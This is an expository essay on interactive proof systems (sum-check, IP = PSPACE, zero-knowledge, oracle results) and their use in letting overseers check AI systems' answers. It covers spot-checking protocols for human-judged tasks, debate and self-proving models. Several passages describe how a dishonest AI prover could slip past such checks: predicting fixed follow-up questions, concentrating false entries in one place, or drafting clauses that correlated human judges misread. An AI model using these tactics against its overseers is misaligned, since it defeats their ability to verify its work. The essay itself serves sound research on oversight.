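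If the verifier in the graph protocol always chose *G*₁, *G*₂, *G*₂, *G*₁, a prover that knew this would answer "1, 2, 2, 1" whether or not the graphs differed. An overseer who asks an AI system a fixed list of follow-up questions has the same problem. The answers certify nothing that a longer written answer could not. A person's questions may be hard to predict in practice, but soundness has to hold even against a prover that has studied the person.

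Some chance of error is also unavoidable. If a verifier could never accept a false claim, any accepted exchange would prove the claim and could serve as a witness, so IP would equal NP.

The verifier's coin tosses don't have to stay secret once they are made. *Trading Group Theory for Randomness* (Babai, 1985), which appeared the same year as Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's paper, independently introduced a version in which the verifier, Arthur, sends only the results of his coin tosses. The prover, Merlin, sees each toss as it happens but cannot predict the next one. The graph protocol would be useless under these rules, since Merlin would see which graph Arthur had picked. But Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that any proof with secret coins has a counterpart with public coins that needs at most two more messages.

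For graphs, the public-coin version relies on counting. Two six-point graphs with no symmetries have 720 renumbered versions each. The pool of all these versions contains 1,440 graphs if the two are not isomorphic and 720 if they are. Arthur announces a random rule, from a suitable family, that assigns every graph one of 4,096 labels, and he picks a target label at random. Merlin has to produce a graph from the pool with that label, plus the renumbering that shows it belongs there. He can do this at least 28% of the time if the pool has 1,440 graphs and at most 18% of the time if it has 720. By repeating the test enough times, Arthur can tell the two cases apart.

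Short exchanges like these probably cannot certify everything in coNP. Babai and Moran (1988) prove that one random challenge and one reply can replace any fixed number of public-coin rounds. They also give a short proof of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos's result that if such an exchange were enough for all of coNP, the *polynomial hierarchy*, an infinite tower of complexity classes built on NP, would collapse to one of its lowest levels. Most theorists doubt that it collapses, so the number of rounds needed to certify coNP claims in general apparently has to grow with the size of the problem.

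### The sum-check protocol

In 1989 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to certify the value of a sum that has far too many terms for the verifier to add up. A sum with four terms is enough to show how it works. Let

$$g(x,y)=x+y+2xy,$$

and do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The prover claims that the values of *g* at the four inputs with *x* and *y* equal to 0 or 1 add up to 6. (They are 0, 1, 1 and 4.)

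In the first round, the prover adds up over *y* only and leaves *x* open as a variable *X*:

$$s_1(X)=g(X,0)+g(X,1)=X+(3X+1)=4X+1.$$

The verifier checks that *s*₁(0) + *s*₁(1) = 1 + 5 = 6. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and computes *s*₁(10) = 41. The prover now has to show that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 41.

In the second round, the prover sends

$$s_2(Y)=g(10,Y)=10+21Y.$$

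The verifier checks that *s*₂(0) + *s*₂(1) = 10 + 31 = 41 and picks another random number, say 7. The prover's formula gives 10 + 147 = 157, which is 56 modulo 101. The verifier then computes *g*(10, 7) = 10 + 7 + 140 = 157 itself, also gets 56, and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 7. It cannot send 4*X* + 1, because 1 + 5 is not 7. The verifier accepts only straight lines here, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 5*X* + 1, which passes because 1 + 6 = 7. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, and these two meet at *X* = 0. If the verifier happens to pick 0, with probability 1/101, the prover can answer honestly from then on and the verifier will accept the false sum. If the verifier picks 10, the false line gives 51 but the true value is 41, so the prover has another false claim to defend.

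The prover might then send 20 + 11*Y*, which passes because 20 + 31 = 51. This line meets the true one, 10 + 21*Y*, only at *Y* = 1, so the prover again avoids detection with probability 1/101. If the challenge is 7, the prover's line gives 97, but the verifier computes *g*(10, 7) = 56 and rejects. Whatever lines the prover chooses, it avoids detection in each round with probability at most 1/101, so its total chance of success is below 2%.

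The prover must send its polynomial before it learns the challenge. A prover that knew the first challenge would be 10 could send 89*X* + 60. This passes the check for the false total, since its values at 0 and 1 add up to 60 + 149 = 209, which is 7 modulo 101. At *X* = 10 it gives 950, which is 41 modulo 101, the true value. The prover could then answer the second round honestly, and the verifier would accept 7.

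With *n* variables, the sum has 2<sup>*n*</sup> terms but the protocol has only *n* rounds. If the polynomial has degree *d* and the arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most *nd*/*p*. For 100 variables, that means 100 rounds instead of about 10<sup>30</sup> additions.

### Counting solutions to show that there are none

Sum-check applies to questions of logic because simple arithmetic can imitate "and", "or" and "not". With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). This translation is called *arithmetisation*. Translating every condition of a problem and multiplying the results gives a polynomial that equals 1 at each solution and 0 at every other combination of true and false. Its sum over all the combinations is the number of solutions.

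To certify that forty exams do not fit into nine slots, the prover can claim that this sum is 0. Every claim in coNP can be translated this way, so questioning can certify all of them. The prime has to be larger than the number of combinations, because otherwise a positive number of solutions might be a multiple of it and look like 0. A large prime also makes the verifier very unlikely to accept a false claim. With 100 variables and 400 conditions of three variables each, the polynomial has degree at most 1,200, and any prime above 2<sup>100</sup> keeps the chance of this error below one in 10<sup>25</sup>.

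### From counting to PSPACE

*IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proves that interactive proofs can certify exactly the problems in PSPACE, those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *Lecture Notes 22*, from a complexity theory course, dates this result to 26 December 1989 and the result it extends, by Lund and his colleagues, to 13 December.

Typical PSPACE questions alternate between "there is" and "for every". For example, the first player can force a win in a game if there is a move such that for every reply there is a further move, and so on to the end. Arithmetisation turns "there is" into a sum and "for every" into a product, and the statement is true if the final value is not zero. That value can be very large, so the prover also supplies a prime that does not divide it.

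Products cause trouble because they raise the degree. In the small example, multiplying over *y* gives *g*(*X*, 0) · *g*(*X*, 1) = *X*(3*X* + 1) = 3*X*² + *X*. This doubles the degree in *X* from 1 to 2, and each further product can double it again. After 100 products, the prover's message could have too many coefficients to send.

The remedy works because only 0 and 1 matter as inputs, and squaring leaves both unchanged. The prover may therefore replace 3*X*² + *X* with 4*X*, since both polynomials equal 0 at *X* = 0 and 4 at *X* = 1. They differ elsewhere, so the verifier uses an extra round with a random challenge to check each replacement. Arora and Barak show that the number of extra rounds grows only as *n*² and the messages stay short.

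No problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof. A machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible exchanges one after another and calculate the best chance any prover has of being accepted. If that chance is at least two thirds, the claim is true.

In principle, then, a person with a computer for the arithmetic could confirm, without following any line of play, that the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. But the prover must be able to answer the person's questions.

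### What the honest prover has to compute

A prover may know that a claim is true and still be unable to prove it in this way. To certify by sum-check that no timetable works, it has to add up exponentially many terms. This is a counting problem in #P, and theorists believe such problems can be much harder than deciding whether a solution exists. According to Arora and Barak, it is an open problem whether a weaker prover could prove that no timetable works. An AI system that had correctly ruled out every timetable might therefore be unable to answer the verifier's questions.

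For some problems, the verifier's questions are no harder than the original problem. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan used this to design *program checkers*, which test a program's answer by asking the same program further questions. If a program reports that *G*₁ and *G*₂ differ, the checker disguises one of them as *H* and asks the program which of the two *H* matches. A program that is right about all graphs always passes. If its answer about *G*₁ and *G*₂ is wrong, it passes *k* such tests with probability at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. A pass supports only this answer, since the program may be wrong about other graphs.

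*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) examines what a verifier can gain when both it and the prover have realistic limits. One example is SETI@home, which sends radio recordings to volunteers' computers to search for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A dishonest volunteer could report that a recording contains nothing without having searched it. The usual safeguard is to send the same recording to several volunteers and assume that most are honest. Goldwasser and colleagues want a single untrusted volunteer to prove the result to a verifier who does little more work than reading the input.

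They describe the calculation as a *circuit*, a network of simple gates in layers. Its size *S* is the number of gates, and its depth *d* is the number of layers, which is also the number of steps that have to happen one after another. The prover first states the output. Sum-check then reduces the claim about each layer to a claim about the layer before it, until only a claim about the input remains, and the verifier can check that by reading the input. For an input of length *n*, the costs are

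- for the honest prover, a polynomial in *S*;
- for the verifier, (*n* + *d*) times a power of log *S*;
- for the messages, *d* times a power of log *S*.

A true claim always passes. A false one passes with probability at most one half, and repeating the protocol lowers that probability. The guarantee holds even if a dishonest prover has unlimited computing power. The circuit must be regular enough that the verifier can work out any part of it from a short description, because reading the whole circuit would take as long as running it.

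How much time the verifier saves depends on the circuit's depth. If a billion gates sit in a thousand layers, the verifier's time depends on the thousand layers, but if each step needs the result of the one before, the depth is close to a billion and the verifier saves little. The bounds also describe how the time grows, and the logarithmic factors can matter at realistic sizes. For a million inputs and a billion gates, log *S* is about 30. If the verifier's time included the number of inputs multiplied by the square of that logarithm, it would take about 900 million steps, nearly as many as there are gates.

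*Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) replaces the condition on depth with one on memory. Its protocol covers calculations that take polynomial time and use memory of at most a small fixed power of *n*, and the number of rounds doesn't grow with the input.

| Claim | Honest prover | Verifier | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two graphs differ | No polynomial-time method known | Polynomial | One question, repeated |
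| A formula has *K* solutions | Sums over 2<sup>*n*</sup> terms | Polynomial | About *n* rounds |
| Any PSPACE claim | Polynomial memory, possibly exponential time | Polynomial | Polynomially many rounds |
| Output of a shallow circuit (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Polynomial in *S* | (*n* + *d*) × power of log *S* | *d* × power of log *S* bits |
| Output of a calculation with little memory (Reingold and colleagues) | Polynomial | Almost linear in *n* | Fixed number of rounds |

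The last two rows are *doubly efficient* protocols. They most closely model an AI system that has done a long, fully specified calculation and has to convince someone who cannot repeat it.

A verifier that is willing to assume the prover has limited computing power can use methods that take less work. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) distinguishes *statistical* soundness, which holds against provers of unlimited power, from *computational* soundness, which holds only against provers limited to polynomial time. Short proofs of the second kind, known as SNARKs, are already in wide use. They rely on the prover being unable to solve certain cryptographic problems in practice. An overseer who uses them with a very capable AI system is therefore assuming that the system cannot break the cryptography, an assumption that sum-check does not need.

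### Certification without understanding

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted to measure how much a proof reveals beyond the truth of the claim. They count a message as *knowledge* only if it conveys the result of a computation the receiver could not feasibly do. A thousand random bits contain information but no knowledge, since anyone can toss a coin a thousand times. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if, whenever the claim is true, the verifier could have produced everything it sees without the prover. What the verifier produces must have the same probabilities as what it sees in the real exchange, or probabilities that no feasible test can distinguish from them.

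The graph protocol comes close to revealing nothing beyond the truth of the claim. A verifier that follows the rules knows each answer before hearing it. It could write a perfect transcript alone by tossing a coin to pick a graph, renumbering the graph's vertices and filling in the right answer. The prover's answers still convince the verifier because the prover gives them without seeing the coin toss.

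A verifier that breaks the rules can learn more. It could send a third graph of unknown origin, and the reply might reveal which of the two graphs it matches. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) describes the same leak in a protocol from number theory and gives a version that prevents it.

Goldreich and colleagues prove that every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists. In their method, the prover shows that a map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring regions differ. The prover randomly swaps the three colours in a valid colouring and puts each region's colour in a sealed envelope (in practice, encrypts it). The verifier picks a border at random, the prover opens the envelopes for the two regions on either side, and the verifier checks that their colours differ. They repeat this with a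 fresh swap and new envelopes each time.

If no valid colouring exists, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides or an envelope without a proper colour. On a map with 100 borders, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of finding the fault in each round, so a lying prover has at most about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. If the colouring is valid, the verifier sees only two different colours chosen at random each time, which it could have made up itself. The verifier therefore becomes almost certain that the map has a valid colouring but gets no closer to finding one.

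Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, describes how someone can convince others that a theorem is true, and that they know a proof, without revealing anything about the proof. The audience would have excellent evidence that the theorem is true but could not explain why, teach the proof or use its ideas elsewhere. An overseer would need more than this kind of proof to understand why an AI system's answer holds, for example to judge whether it will still hold when conditions change.

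A zero-knowledge proof may also be useless to anyone who was not there, because the verifier could have faked the transcript. Babai and Moran point out more generally that when a proof relies on random challenges, the verifier must toss the coins. A recording of an AI system passing an interrogation should therefore convince only people who trust that the questioner chose the questions at random. For public-coin proofs that need just one challenge, Babai and Moran suggest using a random string that everyone has agreed on, such as the output of a Geiger counter. Later readers could then check Merlin's reply for themselves.

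### The last step of sum-check

Most of the checks in sum-check only compare the prover's messages with one another. The prover who claimed the sum was 7 passed all of those checks, since 1 + 6 = 7 and 20 + 31 = 51. The verifier caught the lie only at the end, when it computed *g*(10, 7) for itself and got 56 instead of 97. Without that step, a prover could get any total accepted.

The original claim was about inputs of 0 and 1, which stand for "no" and "yes". The numbers 10 and 7 stand for neither, but the verifier can still evaluate *g* at (10, 7) because it has a formula into which it can put any numbers. Likewise, "*x* and *y*" translates to *xy*, which equals 70 at (10, 7), even though it makes no sense to ask whether 10 and 7 are both true.

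A verifier who could only look up the value of *g* for yes-or-no inputs would have to reconstruct *g*(10, 7) from all four of them:

$$g(x,y)=(1-x)(1-y)\,g(0,0)+x(1-y)\,g(1,0)+(1-x)y\,g(0,1)+xy\,g(1,1).$$

At (10, 7) this gives 0 − 60 − 63 + 280 = 157, or 56 modulo 101, as before. But with 100 variables, the same calculation needs 2<sup>100</sup> values, as many as in the sum the verifier was trying to avoid. The method fails here if correctness is defined by human judgement, because a person can judge an actual contract but not a point such as (10, 7).

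## When the standard of correctness is human judgement

Chen and colleagues show why the protocols for questioning a single prover do not carry over directly to AI oversight, using the example of a company that trains a language model to draft long contracts. Each passage of a draft is right or wrong by the standard of a competent lawyer, but it would cost too much to have a lawyer read a whole contract for each training grade. A computer can combine the lawyer's verdicts on passages, but nobody can write out the rule that produces those verdicts.

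Researchers therefore treat the lawyer as an oracle. They describe the task as a circuit in which most gates do ordinary logic, while *oracle gates* send the lawyer a yes-or-no question and receive the answer. The same model covers lookups in a large database such as the web.

Sum-check fails at an oracle gate because its last step needs a verdict at a point such as (10, 7), which is not a clause. Making up values for such points doesn't help, because even an honest prover's messages will not match the values unless they all fit one low-degree polynomial. But this only shows that sum-check fails, and another method might not need those points.

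### A claim that no single prover can certify

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) ruled out every other method too. It lets the prover and the verifier both consult an oracle whose answer to each string is an independent coin toss. With probability one, some problem in PSPACE then has no interactive proof.

Their problem asks whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the strings of length *n*. A machine with little memory can solve it by going through all the strings and keeping track of a single bit, odd or even. For *n* = 20 there are 1,048,576 strings. Let each one stand for a possible clause that a lawyer would approve or reject, and suppose the verifier has time to ask the lawyer about at most 1,000 of them. The argument then runs as follows:

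1. The verifier's chances of asking about each clause add up to at most 1,000, so there is some clause that it asks about with probability below 0.1%.
2. Suppose the lawyer approves an odd number of clauses. An honest prover can then get this claim accepted with probability above two thirds.
3. Now imagine a second lawyer who disagrees with the first about that one clause and nothing else. This lawyer approves an even number, so the claim is false.
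4. A dishonest prover behaves exactly as the honest one did with the first lawyer. The verifier can notice a difference only if it asks about that clause, so it still accepts with probability above 66%. Soundness allows at most one third.

Any verifier therefore fails with one lawyer or the other. Chang and colleagues pair the oracles this way and show that, once the strings are long enough, each verifier is wrong for more than a third of all oracles. A working verifier has to be right at every length, and the chance of that shrinks to zero.

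The same paper proves that questioning cannot certify all of coNP relative to a random oracle, although it can without an oracle. For example, the claim might be that a lawyer would reject at least one clause in each of about a million packages of twenty clauses. A single package whose clauses all pass would refute the claim, and confirming that they pass takes twenty questions to the lawyer. If the lawyer judges each clause by coin toss, the claim is true about 37% of the time, and exactly one package passes almost as often. A verifier that can ask the lawyer only a limited number of questions will probably never ask about that package, so it cannot tell the two situations apart.

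A theorem *relativises* if it remains true when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Neither does László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund's related theorem that a verifier can certify everything in NEXP by questioning several provers who cannot communicate with each other.

Chang and colleagues also describe a protocol that works with every oracle, though its margin is too small to be useful. Suppose the prover claims that a computation gets from one state to another in 1,024 steps. The verifier asks for the state halfway through, tosses a coin to choose one half, and repeats the process on that half. After ten rounds a single step remains, which the verifier can check with at most one question to the oracle. A true claim always passes. When a claim is false, at least one of its halves is false too, so the coin tosses lead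 to a false step with probability at least 1 in 1,024.

With small adjustments, this method covers all of PSPACE if a proof system only has to accept true claims more than half the time and false ones less than half the time. But telling a claim that always passes from one that fails once in 1,024 tries takes about a thousand repetitions, as much work as following the computation from start to finish. An opponent who knew which half was false could choose which half to check more reliably than a coin flip, and debate relies on a second prover to make that choice.

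### Written proofs lose their shortcut

The *PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem* is promising for anyone who has to check long written justifications. It shows that a prover can rewrite any NP witness so that the verifier needs to read only a fixed number of bits at random positions, however long the proof is. The verifier always accepts a correct proof of a true claim and accepts a purported proof of a false one at most half the time.

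This theorem doesn't relativise either. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow constructs an oracle for which it fails, even if the verifier may read many more bits of the proof than the theorem normally requires. The limit on those bits can be any power *n*<sup>*k*</sup> of the input length *n*. The claim to be proved is then that the oracle answers yes to at least one string of length *n*<sup>2*k*</sup>.

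With *n* = 100 and *k* = 1, the strings are 10,000 bits long and the verifier reads at most 100 bits of the proof. For any given coin tosses, those 100 bits have at most 2<sup>100</sup> possible values, so across all possible proofs the verifier can query the oracle on only a tiny fraction of the 2<sup>10,000</sup> strings. There is therefore some string that the verifier is very unlikely to query, whatever the prover writes. If the oracle answers yes to that string alone, the claim is true, but the verifier can hardly distinguish this oracle from one that always answers no.

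An ordinary witness still works, because the verifier can read all 10,000 bits and query the oracle on them. If the claim is that some page in a library is defamatory in a lawyer's judgement, the prover can give the verifier the page, and the verifier can show it to the lawyer. The lawyer needs the whole page, because a few letters would not be enough for a verdict.

Whether a result relativises can depend on how the model lets machines consult the oracle. In *On the Relativization of Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, Jutla, Patthak and Rudra show that gap amplification, one stage of the PCP proof, relativises. They attribute this surprising result to the checking machine's form of oracle access.

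### What oracle results have to do with overseers

Oracle results have misled theorists before. In *Relativization*, Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues describe conflicting oracle results, where a statement holds with one oracle and fails with another, as a central theme of complexity theory for almost two decades. Many researchers took such a conflict as a sign that the question was beyond current methods. In 1986 Fortnow and Michael Sipser built an oracle relative to which some coNP problem has no interactive proof, and they conjectured that the same was true without an oracle. Three years later Fortnow helped to prove that every coNP problem has an interactive proof.

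Charles Bennett and John Gill proposed that whatever holds for almost all oracles should also hold when there is none. IP = PSPACE is a counterexample, since it holds without an oracle but fails for almost all oracles. Fortnow advises against inferring anything from random oracles.

These warnings are about reasoning from a world with an oracle to a world without one. An overseer who depends on human judgement is already in a world with an oracle, so the failure of IP = PSPACE there is relevant. But unlike a random oracle's answers, a lawyer's verdicts on similar clauses tend to agree, and a prover and a verifier might be able to use that regularity.

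The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, draws a general rule from such results. Chen and colleagues cite its claim that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Under this rule, the same classes need different provers:

| Class to certify | Without an oracle | With any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
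| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate | Two competing provers, with copies of each available for independent questioning |
| RE | Two provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers who can point into tables of unlimited size |

RE contains every question whose "yes" a computer could confirm given unlimited time. The RE row is mostly of theoretical interest, because no real computer can store a table of unlimited size. Competition reaches PSPACE with any oracle because the two sides argue using actual yes-or-no choices and leave the judge an actual question at the end.

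The rule is a heuristic, and "non-relativising result" has no exact definition, so there may be exceptions. It also gives at most a necessary condition, because an oracle that everyone can consult represents the limits of human judgement but not those of the AI systems. A protocol can therefore relativise and still require an honest prover to do more than any machine can. The rule doesn't apply where a stronger verifier is available, such as a program that can check the answer completely without consulting a person.

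### Spot-checking the judgements

The failures so far involve an astronomical number of possible questions, but much smaller tasks have a similar problem. According to Chen and colleagues, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that interactive proofs with a single prover cannot relativise for all computations. The problem arises when a task needs many judgements and its result depends on every one of them.

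Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is acceptable only if every clause is. If the prover hides one bad clause, a verifier who shows a lawyer 100 randomly chosen clauses has a 1% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the verifier must show the lawyer 9,500 clauses.

Chen and colleagues look for tasks that escape this result with a single prover. They want to avoid debate because, as they explain, it assumes that one of the two AI models is honest and that both are evenly matched. One of their conditions is *robustness*. Call the complete list of a task's questions and answers its *ledger*, write ℓ for the number of entries, and let *C* be the rule that turns the answers into a conclusion. The task is ε-robust if, for every input *x*,

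$$C_{Q'}(x)=C^{O}(x)\quad\text{whenever } Q' \text{ has at most } \varepsilon\ell \text{ changed entries.}$$

Here *C<sup>O</sup>*(*x*) is the conclusion from the oracle's real answers and *C<sub>Q′</sub>*(*x*) is the conclusion from the altered ledger. If changing one answer alters which questions come later, the later differences don't count as changes.

Let ℓ be 10,000 and ε be 1%. If the prover's conclusion is false, any ledger that supports it must contain more than 100 wrong entries, because 100 or fewer could not have changed the conclusion. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, which is 200 here, and puts those questions to the lawyer. The chance that it misses every wrong entry is at most

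$$(1-0.01)^{200}\approx 0.13.$$

Checking 460 entries brings the chance below 1%. The number of checks depends on ε and on the error the verifier will tolerate, but not on ℓ. A task with ten million judgements would need the same 200 checks, since more than 100,000 entries would have to be wrong.

Asking the lawyer about a sample isn't enough, because the prover could fill the ledger with easy questions unrelated to the contract or claim a conclusion that doesn't follow from the answers. The prover must also prove that the questions are the right ones and that the answers lead to the conclusion. Once the ledger contains the lawyer's answers, both are ordinary calculations that protocols for delegating calculations can certify.

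Reading the whole ledger would defeat the purpose, so Chen and colleagues also use *interactive proofs of proximity*, where the verifier reads only a few entries of a long input and has to reject the input only if it is far from every acceptable one. Robustness guarantees this distance when the conclusion is false, because the true ledger then differs in more than 1% of its entries from every ledger that would support the conclusion.

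### Questions that depend on earlier answers

If the questions are known in advance, the contract and the lawyer together determine the true ledger. The question for entry 57 is about clause 57, and the verifier can check the prover's version of that entry at any time.

In many reviews, though, the next question depends on earlier answers. If the lawyer finds the liability clause unusual, the next question might be whether the insurance clause makes up for it; otherwise, the review moves on. The right question at entry 57 may then depend on the answers at entries 12 and 30, which may depend on others. Checking the whole chain could take more questions than the verifier can ask.

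Many ledgers are only slightly wrong, and each leads to different later questions. Without a further safeguard, the prover could answer one check from a ledger in which the liability clause is unusual and the next from a ledger in which it is normal. Each reply might fit some nearly correct ledger even though no single ledger fits them all.

The prover must therefore commit to one ledger before it learns what the verifier will check. Chen and colleagues give two ways to do this:

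- The prover sends a *checksum*, a summary built from an error-correcting code. Different ledgers that are close to the same reference ledger always have different checksums, so the prover cannot switch between them. This holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power.
- The prover sends the root of a *hash tree*, a short string computed from the entire ledger. It can later reveal any single entry and prove that the entry was there from the start. To change an entry afterwards, it would have to break the hash function, which is assumed to be infeasible in polynomial time.

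The first method gives statistical soundness and the second gives computational soundness. The table leaves out constant factors. In the first two rows, a false claim passes with probability at most 2<sup>−σ</sup>.

| Task | Soundness | Judgements checked | At ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions known in advance | Statistical | σ/ε | 100σ |
| Robust, questions in *d* successive levels | Statistical | σ*d*/ε, times logarithmic factors | 500σ for five levels |
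| Robust, questions may depend on answers | Computational | 1/ε | 100 |
| Any task with a low-degree oracle | Computational | 1 | 1 |

For 10,000 judgements and ε = 1%, the basic scale is about 100 checks. The protocol in the third row uses 200 and guarantees only that a false claim passes at most half the time, so a careful overseer would want more checks. In the second row, an error below one in a thousand requires σ = 10, which gives 5,000 checks for five levels before including the constants and logarithms. Those could easily eliminate the remaining saving at this size, but with tens of millions of judgements the saving would be large.

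The verifier's computer can still have a lot of work to do when the lawyer is asked few questions. In both statistical protocols, part of the computing time grows with εℓ times the depth of the circuit. A task that tolerates more errors needs fewer human checks but more of this computing time.

### Oracles that fit a polynomial

Chen and colleagues' other protocol does not need robustness. It can detect a single wrong answer among 10,000 with one question if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can evaluate at any point, including points that don't correspond to real questions.

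The prover commits to two polynomials. *G* encodes the questions, so that *G*(1) is the first question, *G*(2) the second, and so on, and *F* encodes the answers in the same way. If the prover is honest, then

$$F(z)=O(G(z))$$

for every number *z* in the arithmetic system, not only for the numbers that label questions. The prover also proves that these questions and answers lead to the claimed conclusion. The verifier then picks a random number *u*, asks for *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*), and puts *G*(*u*) to the oracle. If even one answer is wrong, *F*(*z*) and *O*(*G*(*z*)) are different polynomials of limited degree. They agree at only a few points, so a random *u* almost certainly exposes the lie.

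This fits Fortnow's much earlier argument that the interactive-proof theorems fail to relativise because they use algebraic properties that an arbitrary oracle lacks. As evidence, he shows that IP = PSPACE holds for oracles with an algebraic extension, meaning they also give consistent answers at the intermediate points.

A database can satisfy the condition. The formula that rebuilds *g*(10, 7) from four yes-or-no inputs works for any table of values. A database with 2<sup>20</sup> entries, a little over a million, becomes a polynomial in 20 variables. Computing one intermediate value requires reading every entry. A machine can do this easily, but the verifier has to trust whoever does it.

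No one has a table of a lawyer's verdicts on every possible clause, and *G*(*u*) will almost never be a clause a lawyer could read. Chen and colleagues regard the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn. An overseer might fit such a model to the lawyer's past verdicts and use it as the oracle. The proof would then certify agreement with the model, so a clause that the model misjudged would pass or fail according to the model's verdict rather than the lawyer's.

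### Whether human judgement is robust

Robustness is the more plausible condition for people. Chen and colleagues argue that human judgement contains errors, so a conclusion would not mean very much if a few different answers could overturn it. They add that redundancy could make many tasks more robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

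This argument works well for conclusions about overall quality. Suppose a company wants to know whether at least 60% of 10,000 customer letters are courteous. Changing 100 verdicts doesn't change the answer if the true share is 65%, but it can if the share is 60.5%. The formal definition requires robustness for every input, so an overseer would need to exclude such close cases.

The argument fails for claims that nothing is wrong, such as that a contract has no bad clause, because a single judgement can decide them. Majority votes reduce random errors, but they don't make these claims as robust as spot-checking needs, because a dishonest prover can put all its false entries in one place. If five people judge each of the 10,000 clauses, changing three of the 50,000 verdicts is enough to reverse the majority on one clause, and so the conclusion. The task can therefore tolerate only two changed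 verdicts, which makes 1/ε 25,000, more than the original number of clauses. With more people per clause, 1/ε falls towards 20,000 but never below it.

Even when errors are random, a majority vote reduces them only if people make them independently. If each person is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of five is wrong about 0.9% of the time, just within a 1% tolerance. If all five misread the same kind of clause, the majority is wrong as often as any one of them, and a prover can exploit this by drafting clauses of that kind. Spot-checks would not find the problem, because the verifier compares the ledger with the same people's answers, and the theorem counts whatever the oracle answers as correct.

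Honest provers could also fail the verifier's checks by mispredicting human judgements. In the formal protocols, the prover consults the oracle for every judgement in the ledger. If an AI system had to ask the lawyer all 10,000 questions, the protocol would save no human work, so in practice the system would have to predict the answers. A system that predicts 99.9% of them correctly passes all 200 random checks about 82% of the time, but one that predicts 99% correctly passes only about 13% of the time. The verifier could allow some mismatches, but would then need a larger sample to tell an honest prover's errors from a dishonest prover's lies.

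Chen and colleagues leave experiments to future work, including a study of which realistic tasks are robust. They also point out that their verifier must have a complete description of the task and lack only the time to carry it out. A law firm might be able to turn contract review into a procedure with fixed questions and a rule for combining the answers. Nobody can supply such a procedure for a task that people do not know how to do, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether a single prover could certify the result.

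## Models trained to give answers that can be checked

A proof system specifies what an honest prover should send, but an AI model will send it only if trained to. If someone can write a sound verifier for the task, researchers can train a prover against it and keep the theorem's guarantee. Otherwise, they have to train the verifier too, which makes the guarantee much harder to keep.

### Training a prover against a fixed verifier

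*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he can't tell from that whether 42 is right. The paper proposes a *self-proving model*, which gives an answer and then responds to a verifier's questions about it. A person writes the verifier *V* and proves that it is sound, meaning that it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*, however the model responds.

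The promise about the model is weaker, because no trained model will succeed on every input. Even a nearly honest prover can fail. In sum-check, one wrong coefficient will almost certainly make the verifier reject a true sum. Amit and colleagues therefore measure a model's *verifiability*, which is how often the model *P* gets its answer accepted when inputs come from a fixed distribution μ:

$$\mathrm{ver}(P)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\ y\sim P(x)}\big[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P\big].$$

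Soundness holds for every input, but the model's success rate is only an average over inputs. A model with verifiability β is right at least β − *s* of the time. If *V* rejects an answer, Bob can ask for another, though each new attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

As a test, Amit and colleagues trained a model to compute greatest common divisors and prove the results. For the claim that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, the proof can be the multipliers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides 84 and 30 also divides that sum, so no common divisor exceeds 6. This check never passes a wrong answer. A claim of 12 fails because 12 doesn't divide 30, and a claim of 3 fails because any sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

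*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* proposes two ways to train the prover. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, it attempts the exchange itself and earns a reward when the verifier accepts. A third-party summary of the paper by Papernotes gives a verifiability of 96% on the divisor task for transcript learning with annotated transcripts. A verifier that never errs rejects the other 4% of answers, so the user knows not to rely on them.

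According to Amit and colleagues, the second method has since spread widely under the name reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In many of its uses, though, the checker only compares the model's answer with a stored one. That works during training, but a user with a new question has no stored answer. The training may raise the model's average score without giving the user a way to check a particular answer.

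### Proofs that a machine can check

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, is the clearest case of a fixed verifier. Its *kernel*, a small program, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel does this without querying the prover, so a Lean proof is an ordinary witness. Amit and colleagues count models that produce such proofs as self-proving.

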